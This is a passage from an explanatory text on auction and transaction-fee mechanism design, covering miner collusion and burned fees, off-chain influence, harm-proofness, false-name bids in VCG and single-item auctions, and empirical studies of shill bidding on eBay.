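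The base fee adjusts gradually, so it can be too low after a sudden surge in demand. Users then compete through tips, and the auction works like a first-price auction until the fee rises enough. Fake transactions remain expensive during a surge, because each one burns the base fee and takes the place of a user who would have tipped.

### Why the miner earns nothing

Chung and Shi prove that burning everything is unavoidable. If users bid truthfully and the miner cannot profit from a deal with even one user, the miner's revenue from the auction must be zero, however large the block is. (Miners can still receive a fixed reward for each block, which does not depend on the bids.) For rules with no random element, the proof goes as follows:

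1. Since the other bids set the price a user faces, a change of bid that doesn't cross that price makes no difference to the user. It must make no difference to the miner either, or the miner would pay the user to enter whichever bid earned the miner more.
2. Crossing the price cannot change the miner's revenue. Suppose the price is $10 and the miner's revenue rises by $1 when the user wins. A user with a value of $9.90 could bid $10 and lose 10 cents, and the miner would gain $1. If the miner's revenue fell by $1 instead, a user with a value of $10.10 could bid too little on purpose, giving up 10 cents to earn the miner $1.
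3. Lowering a bid to zero therefore never changes the miner's revenue. Now lower every bid to zero, one at a time. Nobody pays more than they bid, so the miner ends up with nothing, and must have had nothing at the start.

For randomized rules, we can treat the miner and one user as a single bidder who pays the user's payment minus the miner's revenue. Truthful bidding must be best both for the user alone and for the pair. A bidder's chances of winning determine what a truthful auction charges them, so the two payments must be equal and the miner's revenue must be zero.

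When places are limited, the result is worse, because the only rule that meets the same two requirements is one that never sells a place. Suppose a rule meets them and sometimes sells a place to a bid of $10. If enough users with values of $10.01 join that they cannot all fit, at least one of them must lose. The miner can ask that user to bid $10, leave out everyone who was not in the original example, and sell the user the place that the $10 bidder had. The user gains and the miner, who had no revenue to lose, is no worse off, so the rule fails the requirements.

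This last argument applies only if the miner can choose which bids to count. Shi and colleagues use a jointly computed draw, which removes that choice. Their auction can therefore sell places in a full block, but it still burns every payment.

### Fake bids that lose now and win later

The calculations so far treat a losing fake bid as free. Chung and Shi argue that this can understate the cheater's costs. On a blockchain like Bitcoin, nobody can withdraw a transaction once it is public. A fake bid that loses in one block may win a place in a later one, and its fee may then go to a different miner.

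In the first example, this risk would not stop the cheating, because the fake bid of $6.90 brings in an extra $14.70 and can cost at most $6.90 later. Chung and Shi therefore propose a "burning second-price auction", in which the miner's income rises no faster than the possible cost. The winners still pay the highest losing bid, but the miner receives only the sum of a few losing bids recorded in the block, and the software burns the rest.

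With one losing bid recorded, the three winners still pay $2 each. The miner receives $2 of the $6 total and the software burns the other $4. A fake bid of $6.90 would raise the miner's income by $4.90 but might cost $6.90. That risk deters only a miner who is sure, or nearly sure, of having to pay. If the miner expects to pay half the fake bid on average, the cost averages $3.45, which is less than the $4.90 gain, so the fake bid is profitable again.

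The auction can be adjusted for this, but it then sells fewer places. If a losing fake bid has an expected cost of one half, the miner receives half as much, and the software picks one of the three would-be winners at random (half of three, rounded down). The fake bid then raises the miner's income from $1 to $3.45, a gain of $2.45, which is less than the bid's cost. To resist deals with c users, the software must also divide the number of winners by c. The number of places sold approaches zero as the expected cost of a losing fake bid approaches zero.

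### Paying the miner when some users are honest

In *Maximizing Miner Revenue in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, Wu, Shi and Chung (2023) look for rules that pay the miner something. They assume that a group of miners computes the result together, as in Shi and colleagues' draw, and that nobody sees the other bids before bidding. They also assume that at least h honest users take part, each entering one truthful bid, with values drawn independently from a known distribution. An honest majority of bids would not be enough, and the rule has to be given a minimum number of honest users.

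All their rules use the median of the distribution as a posted price. In the versions for blocks with unlimited room, everyone who bids at least the median wins and pays that price. The rules differ in how much of the money goes to the miners.

The simplest is the parity rule, which needs only one honest user. If the number of winners is odd, the miners share one median. If it is even, they get nothing. An honest user is equally likely to be above or below the median, so the number of winners is equally likely to be odd or even, whatever anyone else does. The miners' expected pay is therefore half the median. A winning fake bid costs a full median and does not change that expected pay.

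The protection depends on keeping the bids secret. If the miners could see that the number of winners was even, they could ask a user with a value just below the median to bid the median. The user would lose almost nothing, and the miners would collect the full median. Wu and colleagues prove that the miners' revenue is again zero in any auction where such deals must be unprofitable even for people who have seen the other bids.

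Miners also earn very little under the parity rule. If the median is $10 and 50 users win, the users pay $500 in total and the miners receive $5 on average.

### The threshold rule

Under the threshold rule, the miners share h/4 times the median if at least h/4 bids win, and get nothing otherwise. With h = 100, about 50 honest bids win on average, and the miners share 25 times the median as long as at least 25 bids win.

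Cheating can help only if fewer than h/4 honest bids win. By a standard bound on coin flips, the Chernoff bound, the probability of this is at most e^(−h/16), so the expected gain from cheating is at most

(h/4) × median × e^(−h/16)

For h = 100, this bound is about 0.05 medians, but it is loose. The exact chance of fewer than 25 heads in 100 coin flips is about one in 11 million, which limits the gain to roughly two millionths of a median.

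Fake bids alone never help the miners if there really are h honest users. Each fake bid costs the miners a full median to count, and together the fake bids add less than a quarter of a median to the miners' expected pay. Any gain must come from deals with users whose values are just below the median.

Miners can profit from fake bids if the estimate of h is too high. Suppose the rule assumes 100 honest users but only 45 come, so 22 or 23 bids win on average. Miners who together receive just under half the revenue could add five fake bids. This would raise the probability of 25 or more winners by 54 percentage points, for an expected profit of about 1.7 medians after paying for the fake bids.

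Wu and colleagues suggest estimating h and the median from recent blocks, and argue that the rule tolerates errors. In their example, only 70% of the expected honest users show up and 40% of those will pay the estimated median, so the average number of winners is 0.28h, still above h/4. This margin is safer in a large auction than in a small one. The number of honest winners would fall below h/4 about a fifth of the time with h = 100 and about 1% of the time with h = 1,000.

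Wu and colleagues prove that under any rule of this kind that makes cheating strictly unprofitable, the miners' expected revenue is at most h times the average value. For values uniform on 0 to 1, the threshold rule pays them about a quarter of that limit.

### An exact rule from linear programming

Wu and colleagues' third rule removes even the tiny gain that the threshold rule allows. It assumes that the cheaters control at most d bids, counting both fake bids and those of colluding users. The miners' pay depends on how many bids were entered and how many of them won. Linear programming, a method for solving systems of linear conditions, finds amounts that satisfy two conditions:

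- The miners never receive more than the winners pay.
- The miners' expected pay is exactly h/4 medians, however many of the cheaters' d bids win.

Suppose, for example, that there are three honest users and the cheaters control at most one bid. The table gives one set of payments to the miners, in medians, that meets both conditions.

| Bids entered | No winners | 1 winner | 2 winners | 3 winners | 4 winners |
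|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |

With only three honest bids, one or two win three quarters of the time, so the miners expect 0.75 medians. If a miner adds a fake bid of zero, there are four bids, and the expected pay is still 3/8 × 1 + 3/8 × 2/3 + 1/8 × 1 = 0.75. If the fake bid is high enough to win, the expected pay is the same, 1/8 × 1 + 3/8 × 2/3 + 3/8 × 1 = 0.75, but the miner also has to pay a median for the fake bid.

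Wu and colleagues prove that suitable payments exist whenever

d ≤ (1/8) × √(h/(2 log h))

With natural logarithms, this requires about 870 honest users to tolerate one bid from the cheaters, and about 153,000 to tolerate ten. By comparison, Roughgarden put the capacity of an Ethereum block in 2020 at roughly 600 of the simplest transactions. The proof requires this many users, but the rule can work with fewer. The example above works with three honest users, and similar payments exist for every larger number of bids.

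The limit on the cheaters' bids is a strong assumption. Wu and colleagues defend it by arguing that each fake bid needs an account with money in it and that cheaters have limited budgets. They do not know whether an exact rule could work without the limit.

When a block has only k places, the software draws k winners at random from the eligible bids, and the exact rule pays the miners h/4 medians or k medians, whichever is smaller. With this limit, the rule resists deals with one user but not with more. Wu and colleagues prove that a rule resisting deals with two or more users would leave users with no expected gain, even if some users are assumed honest. Shi and colleagues had found the same without that assumption.

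### Pressure outside the auction

A miner can also influence the bidding without adding or changing any bids. Suppose the miner of an Ethereum block announces that it will include only transactions whose users privately pay an extra $5. If even one user pays, the miner earns more than by following the rules. Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg (2026), in *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, call a rule off-chain influence-proof if the miner can never raise expected revenue by running a separate sale of any kind outside the blockchain. Ethereum's rule does not meet this definition.

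For a posted price with unlimited places, they find that the test requires burning the price's virtual value, φ. The burned amount is the miner's cost of supplying a place, and the miner would like to charge the monopoly price for goods with that cost. The posted price equals this monopoly price only if the amount burned is φ. For values uniform on 0 to 1, a price of 0.8 requires burning 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The table shows what happens with other amounts.

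| Burned per place | Miner's best private offer | Honest revenue per user | Revenue with the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (all of it) | Extra fee of 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | None | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | Refund of 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Other rules fail because a miner can profit from fake bids. Suppose the software burned nothing for the first place sold and 0.8 for the second. A lone user with a value of 0.8 would pay the monopoly price of 0.5. If the miner added a fake bid of 0.79, the software would still sell only one place, because selling a second would not be worth the extra burning. The real user would have to beat the fake bid and pay 0.79. Ganesh and colleagues show that the only influence-proof rule is a posted price with the right amount burned, provided that the rule has no random element, users and miners have no reason to cheat on the blockchain, and the bids are not encrypted.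 This posted-price rule requires unlimited places.

Choosing winners partly by chance allows other designs, such as the position auction. In this auction, a user's chance of getting a place depends on the rank of their bid, and the software burns a fixed amount for each unit of chance. A fake bid just below the real ones raises what every real user pays, because each must now outbid it to keep their higher chance. But the fake bid also has some chance of winning, and the miner must burn money for that chance.

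Suppose there is one place, and the bidders' chances of getting it, in order of rank, are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. Values are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the only real user has a value of 1. The miner adds a fake bid just under 1.

| Lowest accepted bid | Real user pays without the fake bid | Real user pays with it | Extra amount burned | Miner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
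| 0.6 | 0.300 | 0.433 | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.467 | 0.100 | −0.033 |

In the second row, the user pays 0.8 per unit for the 1/6 chance that even the lowest accepted bid would get, and about 1 per unit for the other 1/3. In this example, fake bids never pay if the lowest accepted bid is above 0.75. The general condition is that, when t real users all have the highest possible value, the extra they pay must be less than the extra amount burned:

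t × (xₜ − xₜ₊₁) × (highest value − lowest accepted bid) < xₜ₊₁ × (amount burned per unit of chance)

Here xₜ is the chance that the bidder ranked t wins. The condition requires values to have an upper limit. Without one, the gain from a fake bid would grow with the real users' values while its cost stayed the same, and only a rule that gave every accepted bid the same chance would be safe. The auction in the example is also wasteful, since a lone user who is willing to pay gets the place only half the time. Ganesh and colleagues describe the design as complex and probably impractical.

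An influence-proof rule can still allow some side deals. If the price is 0.8 and the software burns 0.6 of it, the miner keeps 0.2 on each sale. A miner who knows that a particular user values the space at 0.75 can persuade that user to bid 0.8 in return for a 0.1 refund, and both gain. The rule still passes the test because offering everyone the same refund would lose the miner money. According to Ganesh and colleagues, no rule can satisfy both this test and the three earlier requirements, so designers must choose whether to protect against miners who pressure strangers or miners who collude with friends.

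The threat of exclusion may also be weaker in practice than in the model, which covers only one block. A user who refuses to pay the $5 can wait for the next block, which a different miner may assemble.

### Harming others at no cost

The requirements so far concern whether cheating pays, so they do not prevent cheating that harms others but leaves the cheater no better or worse off. In the first example, the $2 bidder could bid $6.90 out of spite. They would still lose and pay nothing, but each of the three winners would pay $4.90 more.

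Zhang, Park and Wu (2026), in *Beyond Incentive Compatibility*, propose a requirement that rules this out, called rational-harm proofness. Anyone who makes an honest participant worse off than if everyone were honest must also make themselves worse off. A weaker version forbids only harm that comes with a profit for the cheater.

This requirement is separate from truthfulness. The second-price auction is truthful but fails the requirement. The first-price auction meets it because Zhang and colleagues compare outcomes with those of honest users who bid their full values. Such users gain nothing even when they win, so nobody can make them worse off. But the first-price auction is not truthful, because bidding their full values is not in users' interest.

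Zhang and colleagues prove that when a single miner chooses the bids, no rule can have all four of these properties: truthful users, an honest miner, positive revenue for the miner, and no way for the miner and one user to do costless harm together. Any three are possible. The first-price auction, for instance, lacks only truthful users.

The proof starts by swapping a losing user for an honest winner. Suppose an honest user bids $10, wins, and pays $5, while another user, who values a place at $7, bids $7 and loses. The miner leaves out the honest $10 bid, and the losing user enters a $10 bid plus a fake $7 bid to replace their original one. The set of bids is the same as before, so the new $10 bid wins at $5. The losing user gains $2, the miner earns the same as before, and the honest winner loses their place. To prevent this, a rule must give a place to everyone whose value is above the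 price a winner pays.

This leads to a contradiction when a block has more bids than places. Suppose a deterministic auction sells a place in such a block.

1. Raise the winning bid above all the others. It still wins at the same price, which is no higher than the highest original bid.
2. Add a new bid between the highest original bid and the winner's. Suppose it loses. Then the miner and a losing user could have entered it as a fake bid at no cost to themselves, so it must not harm the winner, and the winner's price stays below the new bid.
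3. By the argument about swaps, a bid above that price must win. So the new bid wins after all.
4. Repeat until there are more winners than places.

Such a rule therefore sells nothing whenever there are more bids than places. Zhang and colleagues extend this result to rules that use chance, showing that the miner's revenue must be zero even if the rule has to meet only the weaker version of harm-proofness.

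The problem arises because a miner can leave out honest bids at no cost. If a group of miners runs the auction together and fewer than half of them cheat, the random draw at a posted price described earlier meets all of Zhang and colleagues' goals, provided the miners share a small fixed sum whenever at least one place sells. As in Shi and colleagues' version, the bids need not be secret, as long as no miner can exclude a bid and nobody can predict or influence the draw. The randomness is necessary because without it a truthful and harm-proof rule again sells nothing in a crowded block.

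Some side deals remain profitable under this rule. Suppose the price is $10, the miners share $1 if anything sells, and no honest user is willing to pay $10. Miners who receive 40% of the revenue could persuade a user who values the space at $9.70 to bid $10. The user would lose 30 cents and the miners would gain 40 cents. This deal harms nobody, since the other users would have won nothing and the other miners gain 60 cents.

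The requirement also doesn't stop people who are willing to pay to hurt others. In the earlier example of four units at $10 and six eligible bids, suppose each of the six buyers has a value of $25. An outsider who adds one fake bid pays $5.71 on average and lowers the six buyers' combined expected gain by $8.57.

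## Extra bids placed by a buyer under false names

A buyer can benefit from using a false second name in a random draw at a posted price, a sampled auction or an all-pay auction, but never in an ordinary second-price auction for one item.

Suppose a buyer in a second-price auction values the item at $10 and the best rival bid is $8. With one truthful bid, the buyer wins and pays $8. Adding a bid of $7 under another name changes nothing, and adding a bid of $9 raises the price to $9. Adding a bid of $12 raises the price to $10, because the buyer's first bid is now the second highest. Only the buyer's highest bid can win, and the others can raise the price but never lower it. Bidding under several names is therefore never better than entering the highest of those bids alone, so one truthful bid is still best.

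An auction is false-name-proof, or Sybil-proof, if a buyer can never gain by adding names, whatever the other buyers bid.

### Several items at once

In a combinatorial auction, the seller offers several items and buyers can bid on packages. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule extends the second-price rule to such sales. The auctioneer divides the items so that the winning bids add up to as much as possible. Each winner then pays the loss their presence causes the other buyers, which is the highest total the others' winning bids could have reached without that winner, minus their total now. With a single item, this is the second-highest bid. If every buyer uses only one name, no buyer can gain by bidding anything other than their true values.

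Suppose two items are for sale. A rival wants only the pair and bids 1.0 for it, while another buyer values the pair at 1.2. If this buyer bids truthfully under one name, they win both items and pay 1.0, because the rival would otherwise have won the pair. Now suppose the buyer uses two names, each bidding 0.9 for a different item. The two bids total 1.8 and beat the rival's. Without the first name's bid, the rival would win the pair with a bid of 1.0. With it, the only other winning bid is the second name's 0.9. The first name therefore pays the difference, 0.1. The second name pays the same amount for the same reason, so the buyer gets both items for 0.2 instead of 1.0.

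In another sale, the two items are identical units. The rival wants just one and bids 0.5, and the buyer values each unit at 0.6. A truthful bid for both wins them for 0.5. If the buyer instead uses two names and bids 0.6 for one unit under each, the rival would win a unit if either bid were removed. The buyer therefore pays 0.5 under each name, or 1.0 in total.

| Buyer's bids | Total price if the rival wants only the pair, at 1.0 | Total price if the rival wants one unit, at 0.5 |
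|---|---|---|
| One bid of 1.2 for both | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Two names bidding 0.6 each | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Two names bidding 0.9 each | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Two names bidding 1.0 each | 0 | 1.0 |

The difference is what one item is worth to the rival. A rival who needs the pair has no use for a single item, so once one name has taken an item, the other does no further harm by taking the second. The rule therefore charges neither name for the loss they cause together. A rival who wants only one item would be satisfied with either, so the rule charges each name for a loss that the rival suffers only once.

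Sakurai, Yokoo and Matsubara (1999), in *A Limitation of the Generalized Vickrey Auction in Electronic Commerce*, first pointed out this weakness.

### The exact condition for profitable splitting

Sher (2008), in *Optimal Shill Bidding in the VCG Mechanism*, works out the cheapest way to win a package with false names when the buyer knows the other bids. Let N be all the items on sale, B the package the buyer wants, and w(S) the most that the rivals together bid for a set of items S. With one name, the buyer pays

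w(N) − w(N without B)

If the buyer splits B into parts and uses one name for each, the name that wins part P pays

w(N without B, plus P) − w(N without B)

A buyer who splits a package B among false names pays, for each part, what that part would add for rivals who already had everything outside B. Each name must bid high enough to win its part even if the buyer's other names were absent, which is why bids of 1.0 in the table beat bids of 0.9. Sher proves that some buyer could profit from false names exactly when some package can be split into parts that cost less in total than the whole.

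In the first sale above, each part costs 0 and the whole costs 1.0. In the other, each part costs 0.5 and so does the whole. More generally, false names never help against rivals for whom the items are substitutes, meaning each extra item adds less value the more they already have. If each extra item adds more value the more they already have, the buyer does best to bid on each item under a separate name. When the rivals' bids mix the two patterns, finding the best split is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large sale.

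Whether the condition holds can depend on how many items the seller offers. Suppose the rivals would pay $1 for one item and a total of $3 for either two or three. If three items are on sale, the buyer can't save money by splitting the bids among several names. Winning all three, for example, costs $3 whether the buyer uses one name or three. If only two are on sale, winning both costs $3 under one name but $2 under two names.

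False names can also send items to a buyer who values them less. In Sher's example, a rival values either of two items alone at $1 and the pair at $4, while the buyer values each item at $1.50 and the pair at $3. With truthful bids, the rival wins both and pays $3. If the buyer instead enters two names that each bid $3.50 for a different item, each name wins and pays $1, and the buyer gains $1. The total value of the allocation falls from $4 to $3, and the seller's revenue falls from $3 to $2.

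The buyer takes a risk by bidding $3.50 for an item worth $1.50. If the rivals turned out to be two people who each wanted a different item at $3, the buyer would pay $6 for items worth $3 in total. Sher proves that no false-name strategy always does at least as well as truthful bidding, and that no strategy is always best once false names are possible.

### No efficient combinatorial auction is safe

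Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004), in *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions*, prove that changing the payments cannot fix this. No combinatorial auction can be false-name-proof and also efficient, meaning that the items always go where they create the most value. For truthful auctions in which losers pay nothing, the first sale above shows why:

1. Suppose two separate buyers each bid 0.9 for one item and the rival bids 1.0 for the pair. An efficient auction must sell to each of the two buyers as long as that buyer bids more than 0.1. In a truthful auction, a winner pays the lowest bid that would have won, so each pays 0.1.
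2. By the same reasoning, a single buyer who wants the pair must pay 1.0.
3. The auctioneer cannot distinguish two buyers from one buyer with two names, so the single buyer can win the pair for 0.2.

A seller can protect against false-name bids by giving up some value. Selling everything as one bundle in a second-price auction is false-name-proof, but in step 1 the rival would win the pair, creating 1.0 of value instead of 1.8. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) presents a false-name-proof auction that created more value than the bundle in simulations, though it does not guarantee an efficient result. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2019) cites an earlier proof that no false-name-proof auction of m items that meets some reasonable conditions can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the highest possible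 value. This limit is two thirds with two items and a fifth with nine.

Bidding under several names is harmless in some multi-unit auctions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design*, study an auction of a divisible good to buyers with fixed budgets. As the price rises, a buyer secures any part of the supply that the other buyers' remaining demand no longer covers. The researchers prove that a buyer cannot gain by splitting into any number of names, as long as the budgets declared under those names total no more than the buyer's real budget. An auctioneer can enforce this limit by requiring bidders to deposit their declared budgets.

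### Buyers who are unsure about their rivals

A buyer may not know whether the rival wants one unit or the pair. In the table, splitting into two bids of 1.0 saves 1.0 if the rival wants the pair and costs an extra 0.5 if the rival wants one unit. The split therefore saves money on average only if the probability that the rival wants one unit is below two thirds.

Gafni and colleagues find that this fraction holds much more generally. In their model, there are two identical items, and each bidder wants one item with probability q and otherwise wants exactly two. Every bidder's value per item comes from the same distribution. With two bidders, if q is at least 2/3, bidding truthfully under one name is an equilibrium for every distribution of values.

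For particular distributions, a smaller q can be enough. Suppose the rival's value per item is uniform on 0 to 1, and a buyer who values each item of a pair at 1 splits her bid into two bids of 1. On average, splitting saves her 1/2 against a rival who wants the pair and costs her 1/2 against one who wants a single item, so it breaks even at q = 1/2. Gafni and colleagues conjecture that the threshold is also 1/2 for uniform values with three or more bidders, and have confirmed this by computer algebra for up to nine bidders.

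With three or more bidders, no q below 1 is enough for every distribution. Gafni and colleagues give an example in which a buyer wants one item, worth 1, and faces two rivals with values of 0.6 per item. The buyer bids 1 for one item and bids 0.5 for the other under a false name.

- If both rivals want the pair, a truthful bid of 1 loses to 1.2. The two names together bid 1.5 and win. They pay 0.7 and 0.2, so the buyer gains 0.1, even after paying for an unwanted item.
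- If at least one rival wants a single item, the buyer's real bid wins and pays 0.6, with or without the false name.

Here the false name helps in one case and never hurts, but with only one rival it could hurt. If that rival wanted one item, the buyer would win for free with its real bid alone, and adding the false name would raise its price to 0.5.

For the distributions Gafni and colleagues tested, the threshold rose with the number of bidders, although one might expect competition to make false names less useful. The two-bidder result also requires value per item to have the same distribution for single items and pairs. Without that assumption, false names can be profitable no matter how rarely rivals want the pair.

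### The only safe rule for a single item

For a single item, the second-price auction is false-name-proof, but it always sells to the highest bidder. Some sellers would like to spread the goods more widely. Concert organisers often price tickets low so that fans with less money have a chance, and resellers use false names to get around limits on tickets per buyer. Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024), in *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, ask whether any other rule could resist false names. They require the following:

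- **Non-wasteful.** The item always goes to somebody.
- **Symmetric.** The rule treats all bidders alike.
- **Truthful.** Bidding v is always a best choice.
- **Proof against false names.** A buyer who bids v never gains by adding one extra name, whatever it bids.
- **No charge for bidding zero.** A bidder who values the item at nothing pays nothing.

The second-price auction, with ties broken at random, is provably the only rule that meets all five requirements. The result also holds for a divisible good, where a bidder's chance of winning becomes their share of the good.

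Adding a lottery to an auction can make false names profitable. Suppose the seller usually holds a second-price auction but, 20% of the time, gives the item to a random bidder for free. This mechanism is non-wasteful, symmetric and truthful. With two bidders who value the item at $10 and $5, the $10 bidder expects to gain 0.8 × $5 + 0.2 × 1/2 × $10 = $5. If that bidder adds a false name that bids zero, their chance of winning the lottery rises to 2/3 and their expected gain to $5.33.

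A cleverer lottery could charge for tickets or favor high bidders, so the proof has to rule out every alternative. It considers a bidder with value u who faces rivals that all have a lower value v:

1. The bidder could add a name that bids v. Suppose there are now n bids of v, and the real bid wins with probability x. By symmetry, the extra name wins with probability (1 − x)/n and pays at most v for a win, so it gains at least (u − v)(1 − x)/n.
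2. To make this unprofitable, each additional rival must reduce the bidder's honest gain by at least that much. If 1 − x stayed above some fixed amount in large crowds, these reductions would add up like 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit. But the honest gain against one rival is finite, so x must come arbitrarily close to 1 in some large crowds.
3. A bid even slightly above v therefore wins almost certainly against such a crowd, and the bidder gains almost u − v. Since more rivals never help, the gain against a single rival is at least u − v.
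4. With two bidders, let v vary evenly between 0 and u. Because the item always goes to one of them and the rule is symmetric, the average gain must be exactly u/2. The average of u − v is also u/2, so the gain can never be more than u − v, which is what the second-price auction gives.

Pan and colleagues then extend the result to more bidders one at a time. Their argument depends on the rule applying to any number of bidders. The result also covers more elaborate formats. If a symmetric format gives every buyer a strategy that is best whatever the others do, even one that uses several names, then a rule that only asks for values can produce the same outcome and is truthful and false-name-proof.

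### Where the result stops

If sellers drop the requirement that the item always sells, a second-price auction with a fixed reserve price meets the others. So does a lottery in which each of n bidders wins with probability equal to their share of the total bids, divided by 2ⁿ. Each extra name halves the chance that anybody wins, which is enough to deter buyers from adding names. But the item sells only a quarter of the time with two bidders and about 0.1% of the time with ten. Pan and colleagues do not know whether a less wasteful lottery exists.

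A first-price auction is not truthful, but it resists false-name bids. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (2026) explains that if a buyer has bid their full value v, an extra bid below v cannot beat it, and one at or above v earns nothing if it wins. Ties can create an exception. If two buyers each bid $5 for an item worth $10 to them, one who enters the same bid twice raises their chance of winning a random tie-break from 1/2 to 2/3. A raffle also resists false names if each bidder's chance is proportional to what they pay, because two names with five tickets each have the same total chance as one name with ten.

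The theorem also fails when there are several identical units and each buyer wants one. Under one of Pan and colleagues' rules for two units, if the third-highest bid is at least half the highest, the seller gives one unit each to two of the three highest bidders, drawn at random. Otherwise, the two highest bidders win as usual.

Suppose the bids are $10, $8 and $6. Each bidder has a 2/3 chance of winning, and a winner pays the lowest bid that would have kept them in the draw, which is $4 for the $10 bidder and $5 for the others. The $10 bidder's expected gain is $4. If that bidder also bids $10 under another name, they are certain to get a unit but sometimes get two. Their average total payment rises to $8, so their expected gain falls to $2.

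Finally, the seller can require only that false names be unprofitable on average when the other buyers are honest and their values come from a known distribution. Pan and colleagues design a lottery that meets this weaker requirement. If at least two bids reach a ticket price, the seller picks one of those bidders at random, and the winner pays the ticket price. Otherwise the seller holds a second-price auction. The ticket price rises with the number of names, n, and is (n − 1)/n for uniform values.

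With two buyers, the ticket price is 1/2, and a buyer who values the item at 0.9 expects to gain 0.425, compared with 0.405 in an ordinary second-price auction. If that buyer adds a false name that bids zero, the ticket price rises to 2/3 and the expected gain falls to 0.417. If the false name also bids 0.9, the expected gain falls to 0.207.

A buyer who knows the other bid can still profit from adding a false name. If the buyer values the item at 0.9 and the rival has bid 0.6, bidding honestly puts the buyer in a lottery with a 1/2 chance of winning the item for 0.5, an expected gain of 0.2. Adding a false name that bids zero raises the ticket price above the rival's bid, so the buyer wins outright for 0.6 and gains 0.3.

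### When each identity costs money

These results assume that names are free. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) instead lets each name cost c. Ordinary auction theory in effect assumes that c is infinite, and most work on false names assumes that it is zero. A rule that is safe when names are free is also safe at any cost, so a cost can only add to the safe rules.

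A small cost for each identity may do little to deter false names. In one example, a $10 reward is split equally among all registered identities, and each identity costs $0.10 to register. If there are three other identities, a participant with one name nets $2.40 and a participant with two nets $3.80. The best choice is 14 names, which nets about $6.84.

If all four participants act this way, Mazorra Roig and Della Penna's formula gives an equilibrium in which each uses 18 or 19 names, and together they spend about $7.50 to share $10. A second name raises a participant's share from $2.50 to $4 when the others use one each, so one name each is an equilibrium only if a name costs at least $1.50.

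The alternative is to shrink the reward as more names register. If n identities share n/2ⁿ⁻¹ of the reward, a participant who adds a second name has two shares, each worth half as much, and gains nothing. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna prove that no safe rule of this kind pays out more. But this rule pays out only half of the reward when there are four participants, and about 2% when there are ten.

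False names can also undermine a bidder cartel. Suppose a cartel of four saves $3 in a second-price auction, and the winner splits it equally among the three losers. A loser who joined under two names would collect two of four shares, or $1.50, instead of $1. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna show that no cartel can resist false names if it always gives the item to the member who values it most and shares out all the savings. A cartel that burns part of the savings can resist them and still make a profit.

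If each extra identity costs money, some single-item lotteries no longer reward false names. In the earlier example, the extra name was worth 33 cents to the $10 bidder, so a cost above that would deter the bidder from using one. If the seller gives the item away by lottery with probability δ, and there are n bidders with one name each, a second name is worth δv(n − 1)/(n(n + 1)) to a bidder with value v. This is never more than δv/6. If an extra identity costs $1 and nobody values the item above $10, the seller could give the item away by lottery with probability up to 60% without giving anyone a reason to use false names. Pan and colleagues leave open which other rules become possible when identities cost money.

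To protect the VCG rule, the cost of an extra identity must be much higher. In the first sale above, the buyer can cut the price from 1.0 to zero by bidding 1.0 under each of two names, so an extra identity would have to cost as much as the buyer would otherwise pay for the items.

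## How common fake bids are and what they do to prices

Researchers can rarely prove that a bid is fake. A bid from the seller's own internet address would be strong evidence, but auction sites do not share those addresses. Sellers can also open as many accounts as they like, or hire people to bid for them. Most researchers instead look for bidders who behave as a shill would, or place shill bids themselves in an experiment (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2020, *How Serious is Shill Bidding in Online Auctions?*).

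### Suspected shills on eBay

Chen and colleagues studied auctions of used Toyotas on eBay Motors between June 2008 and March 2009. eBay showed only the first and last characters of most bidders' account names, so the researchers used those characters, feedback scores and bidding habits to work out which bids came from the same person. In a test on 1,691 bidders whose full account names were visible, this method identified 81% correctly.

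Chen and colleagues rated bidders on seven traits. Their typical shill sticks to one seller's auctions, bids often, answers rival bids quickly, raises the price by the smallest step, starts early, stops well before the end and rarely wins. They used one statistical method to condense the traits into three scores and another to sort bidders into four groups on each score. They classed a bidder as a shill if the bidder fell into the most suspicious group on at least two scores. In total, 8.85% of bidders were classed as shills, and 22.2% of listings had at least one of them.

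Chen and colleagues had no confirmed shills to test this method on. Sticking to one seller, perhaps the most telling trait, carried almost no weight in the scores. The scores for timing and bid increment never flagged the same bidder, so every suspected shill was someone who rarely won and had a suspicious score on only one of the two. A bargain hunter who makes a few small bids early in the week and then gives up could fit this description.

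The estimated share of listings with shill bids is especially sensitive to honest bidders being mistaken for shills, because one suspect is enough to flag a listing. If 3% of honest bidders looked like shills, an auction with two honest bidders would be flagged 6% of the time, and one with ten would be flagged 26% of the time.

The method can also miss shills who behave differently. In *Cyber-Shilling in Automobile Auctions*, Grether, Porter and Shum (2015) ran an experiment with an online company that sells used cars, varying how much a bidder could raise the price at once. They found a small group of bidders in Texas who seemed to be working for sellers, but no such pattern in New York. According to Chen and colleagues, the Texas group had seven members, who usually raised the price in large jumps to make the auction more exciting. In the eBay study, by contrast, small steps were a sign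 of a shill.

Chen and colleagues point out that two earlier studies reached similar figures. Kauffman and Wood (2005) looked for people who bid on a rare coin when they could have bid the same or less for an identical one in another auction, and found this 23% of the time. Nikitkov and Bay (2010) found signs of shilling in 37 of 186 auctions of cars, laptops and perfumes, or 20%. But the two studies defined shilling differently, and Kauffman and Wood's definition would include an honest collector who had not noticed the other coin. Machine-learning studies have put the share of shills between 5% and 26%.

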